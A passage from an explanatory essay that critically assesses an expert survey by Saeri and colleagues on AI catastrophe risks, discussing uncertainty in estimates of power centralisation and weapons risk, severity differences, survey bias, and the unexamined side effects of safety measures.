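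A gap of two or three points is too small to support a strong conclusion. The 95% interval for power centralisation without new measures runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in it. Risks that start higher also have more room to fall, as Saeri and colleagues point out. The power centralisation category also includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of rich companies and others of dictators.

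Outcomes within the same level can differ greatly in severity. A loss of $100 billion and a million deaths both count as catastrophic, and according to the study, a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths. An 18% chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation may therefore be worse, or much less bad, than a 21% chance of one from weapons. The answers are averages of what experts believed, and specialists who volunteer for a survey of AI risks are probably more worried than most. An earlier forecasting tournament, which counted only disasters killing some 800 million people, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

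Such estimates can still show what informed people worry about and where they disagree. They also roughly indicate which dangers specialists expect to remain under ordinary policy. The experts gave developers and governments the main responsibility for dealing with nearly every risk, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Developers and governments also control most of the measures in the nine cases, and users and the public would have to live with any abuse of those measures.

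The study provides only weak evidence on the control dilemma. The fall in power centralisation might suggest that experts did not expect safety measures to concentrate power on balance. But the description of those measures was deliberately brief, so one expert could have imagined strict limits on who may use AI and another tougher competition law. Saeri and colleagues say they did not examine the side effects of measures. A survey that did would have to describe a specific restriction, such as a licence for frontier training, and ask the same experts how it would change both the risk of misuse and the risk of abuse by the licensing body.
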